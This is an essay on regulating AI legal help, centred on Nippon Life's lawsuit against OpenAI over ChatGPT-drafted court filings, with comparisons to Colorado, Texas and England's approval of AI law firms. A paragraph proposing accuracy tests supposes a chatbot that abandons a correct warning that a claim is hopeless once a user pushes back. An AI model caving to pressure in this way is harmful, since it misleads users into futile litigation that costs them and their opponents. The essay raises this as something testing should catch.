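Most people in the United States who use AI for legal help now seem likely to get it from general chatbots, whose makers do not advertise them as lawyers. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that two recent studies flagged AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen each year since ChatGPT appeared. AI-detection software makes mistakes, so the 18% figure is rough, but those mistakes are less likely to explain the rise.

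A case in Illinois will test whether the licensing laws apply to these chatbots. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her that the release she had signed made this impossible, so she turned to ChatGPT. Nippon Life alleges that the chatbot helped her draft a motion to reopen the case, and that after the court refused, she used it to start a new lawsuit. She also filed 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements with its help, according to the complaint as quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

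Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that it had interfered with a settlement, practised law without a licence and abused the court process (*Nippon v. Open AI Complaint*, 2026). It is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*). In May OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible for what they file (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). The case was still pending in October.

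Nippon Life's lawsuit may end without settling the general question. A 1917 Illinois law bans corporations from providing legal services and seems the natural one to use against a company, but Kalish points out that Nippon Life relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals.

The case is also weak support for licensing. Dela Torre had a licensed lawyer, who gave her what appears to be correct advice, and she went looking for a different answer. Licensing laws exist mainly to protect clients, but she has made no complaint. Her opponent complained, after its legal bills went up. If the ban does cover ChatGPT, it also covers correct answers, such as telling someone in her position that a signed release ends the matter.

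A test of accuracy would address the problem more directly. A certifier could give a chatbot several hundred requests to reopen settled claims, most of them hopeless, and count how often it told users that a hopeless claim was hopeless. The test would have to include users who push back after the first discouraging answer, since a chatbot that changes its answer on the third attempt would be little use to someone as determined as Dela Torre.

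Some states are instead relaxing control of entry. In September 2025 the office that regulates lawyers in Colorado adopted a policy that makes prosecuting developers of legal help software a low priority. Developers must work under a lawyer's supervision and tell users clearly that they are not lawyers. The policy runs for an initial three years so that the state can see whether it helps consumers, according to the ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*. IAALS, the institute behind much of Utah's sandbox, has since published *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, a toolkit for states that want to do the same.

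A regulator can adopt a promise not to prosecute quickly and without new legislation, but can also reverse it easily, so a company can rely on it only to a limited extent. The policy does not change the definition of legal practice, and it does not by itself stop a private company such as Nippon Life from suing. It also requires a supervising lawyer, which excludes the general chatbots that people already use unless their makers hire a lawyer to supervise them.

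More than 25 years ago, Texas exempted software from its ban on practising law without a licence, provided that the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer. This is about as light as control of entry can be. The legislature acted while Parsons Technology, which sold legal forms on disk with instructions, was appealing a federal court's ruling that it had broken the ban. When Nippon Life sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Such a rule would penalise false claims of status, much as the FTC did, but not wrong advice from a chatbot that makes no such claims.

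### Whether the rules have reduced supply

The Texas episode fits the explanation that Benjamin Barton, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, gives for how legal technology grew under some of the strictest rules in the world. Companies such as LegalZoom sold cheap documents to people who mostly would not have hired a lawyer anyway. By the time regulators objected, the companies had so many customers that a ban would have been unpopular. Lawyers kept their monopoly in the courtroom but lost much of it elsewhere. In North Carolina, LegalZoom ended a long dispute in 2015 by agreeing, among other things, to have a lawyer licensed in the state review its blank templates. This form of certification costs little because the lawyer reviews each template once rather than every customer's document.

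The rules may have done harm even though the industry grew. LegalZoom could pay for years of litigation, but a smaller company with a better product might have given up after the first letter from a state bar. *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions*, a policy paper from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), argues that the differences between states are themselves a serious barrier, since a company has to satisfy each state's definition of legal practice separately. The rules also burden specialists most. A start-up that builds a tool for tenants facing eviction is plainly offering legal help, which attracts regulators' attention. A general chatbot will answer the same tenants' questions among millions of others, probably with fewer safeguards, and the ban has evidently not stopped people from using it. The rules may therefore be reducing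 the supply of careful help more than that of careless help.

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026), Justin Curl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan treat regulation as only one of three bottlenecks. The second is that litigation is a contest. If AI lets one side produce twice as many documents, the other side has to answer them, and both may end up doing more work for the same result. The third is that the people the system requires, above all judges, can read and hear only so much.

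Both effects are visible in the cases above. Nippon Life had to respond to Dela Torre's motions. Young says that without Garfield.Law, Taquidir's case would not have existed, and he presents the work it made for the defendant's solicitors and two barristers as a benefit. That work was a cost to the defendant, though this may matter less if the business owed the money. The hearing also took three hours of a judge's time. England has about 1,800 full-time judges, and removing every restriction on entry would not increase that number and might lengthen the queue for hearings.

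Garfield.Law recovered or resolved about £500,000 of debts in its first 13 months. If it had opened eight months earlier and worked at the same rate, users would have dealt with about £300,000 of debts sooner. Most of that money was not lost, because an English creditor generally has six years to sue on a contract. If we assume that a tenth was lost because debtors went out of business or creditors gave up, the delay cost users roughly £30,000.

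The average claim was worth around £830, so the scrutiny would justify that loss if it saved about 37 claims from being ruined. Users were starting about 46 claims a month, so a fault that ruined every claim would have ruined 37 in under four weeks. Eight months of questions therefore looks reasonable if there was a fair chance of finding such a fault. The calculation leaves out the SRA's and the firm's own costs, and the result would be different for a service with 100,000 users waiting.

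It also counts only a firm that gained approval. The founders of Garfield.Law and LawFairy had both been partners in commercial law firms, with the savings and experience to spend years on a product before earning anything from it. Such people may be the most likely to have the idea, but a housing adviser with a good program and no savings might have to give up during eight months of questions, and would not appear in a count of refusals.

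The English approach has not stopped regulated firms from entering the market or charging low prices. Conclusive Legal, which offers fixed-price litigation using AI, opened in November 2026, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). But a handful of firms in 18 months is a small supply relative to the country's need. When the SRA's chief executive approved the first one, he said that many people and small businesses struggle to get legal help.

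### Figures that neither country has

Garfield.Law publishes the number of claims started and the money recovered or resolved. To judge whether clients are safe, one would also need the share of claims that failed because of a mistake in the papers, and the corresponding share for creditors who used a solicitor or had no help. To judge whether debtors are safe, one would need to know how often courts later cancel default judgments obtained by the software. County courts hold the records, so if the firm identified its claims by number, a researcher could compare 600 of them with 600 similar claims without involving any client.

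To show how much of a burden its control of entry is, the SRA could publish how many AI firms applied, how long each waited, and how many gave up or changed their product because of its questions. The last number matters most. The wait has some benefit if the SRA's questions regularly lead firms to fix faults, but probably very little if firms finish the process with their software unchanged.

The largest gap in the evidence from England concerns unregulated services, because no legal regulator collects complaints about them. Researchers could start to fill it by putting the same 300 employment law questions to Valla, Contend, a general chatbot and a sample of solicitors, and having experienced lawyers mark the answers without knowing their source.

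In the United States, the FTC's case against DoNotPay established that the company lacked evidence, but not how many customers lost a claim or a defence. Prosecutions for unauthorised practice do not measure harm either, because the offence does not depend on whether the advice was bad. Differences between state rules frustrate companies, but researchers can use them to study the effects of strict rules. Texas has exempted software since the late 1990s, and Colorado relaxed its enforcement in 2025. If strict rules protect people, more tenants and debtors should lose because of defective computer-generated documents in Texas than in comparable states with a broad ban. If strict rules mainly keep help away, fewer people in Texas should lose because they filed nothing.
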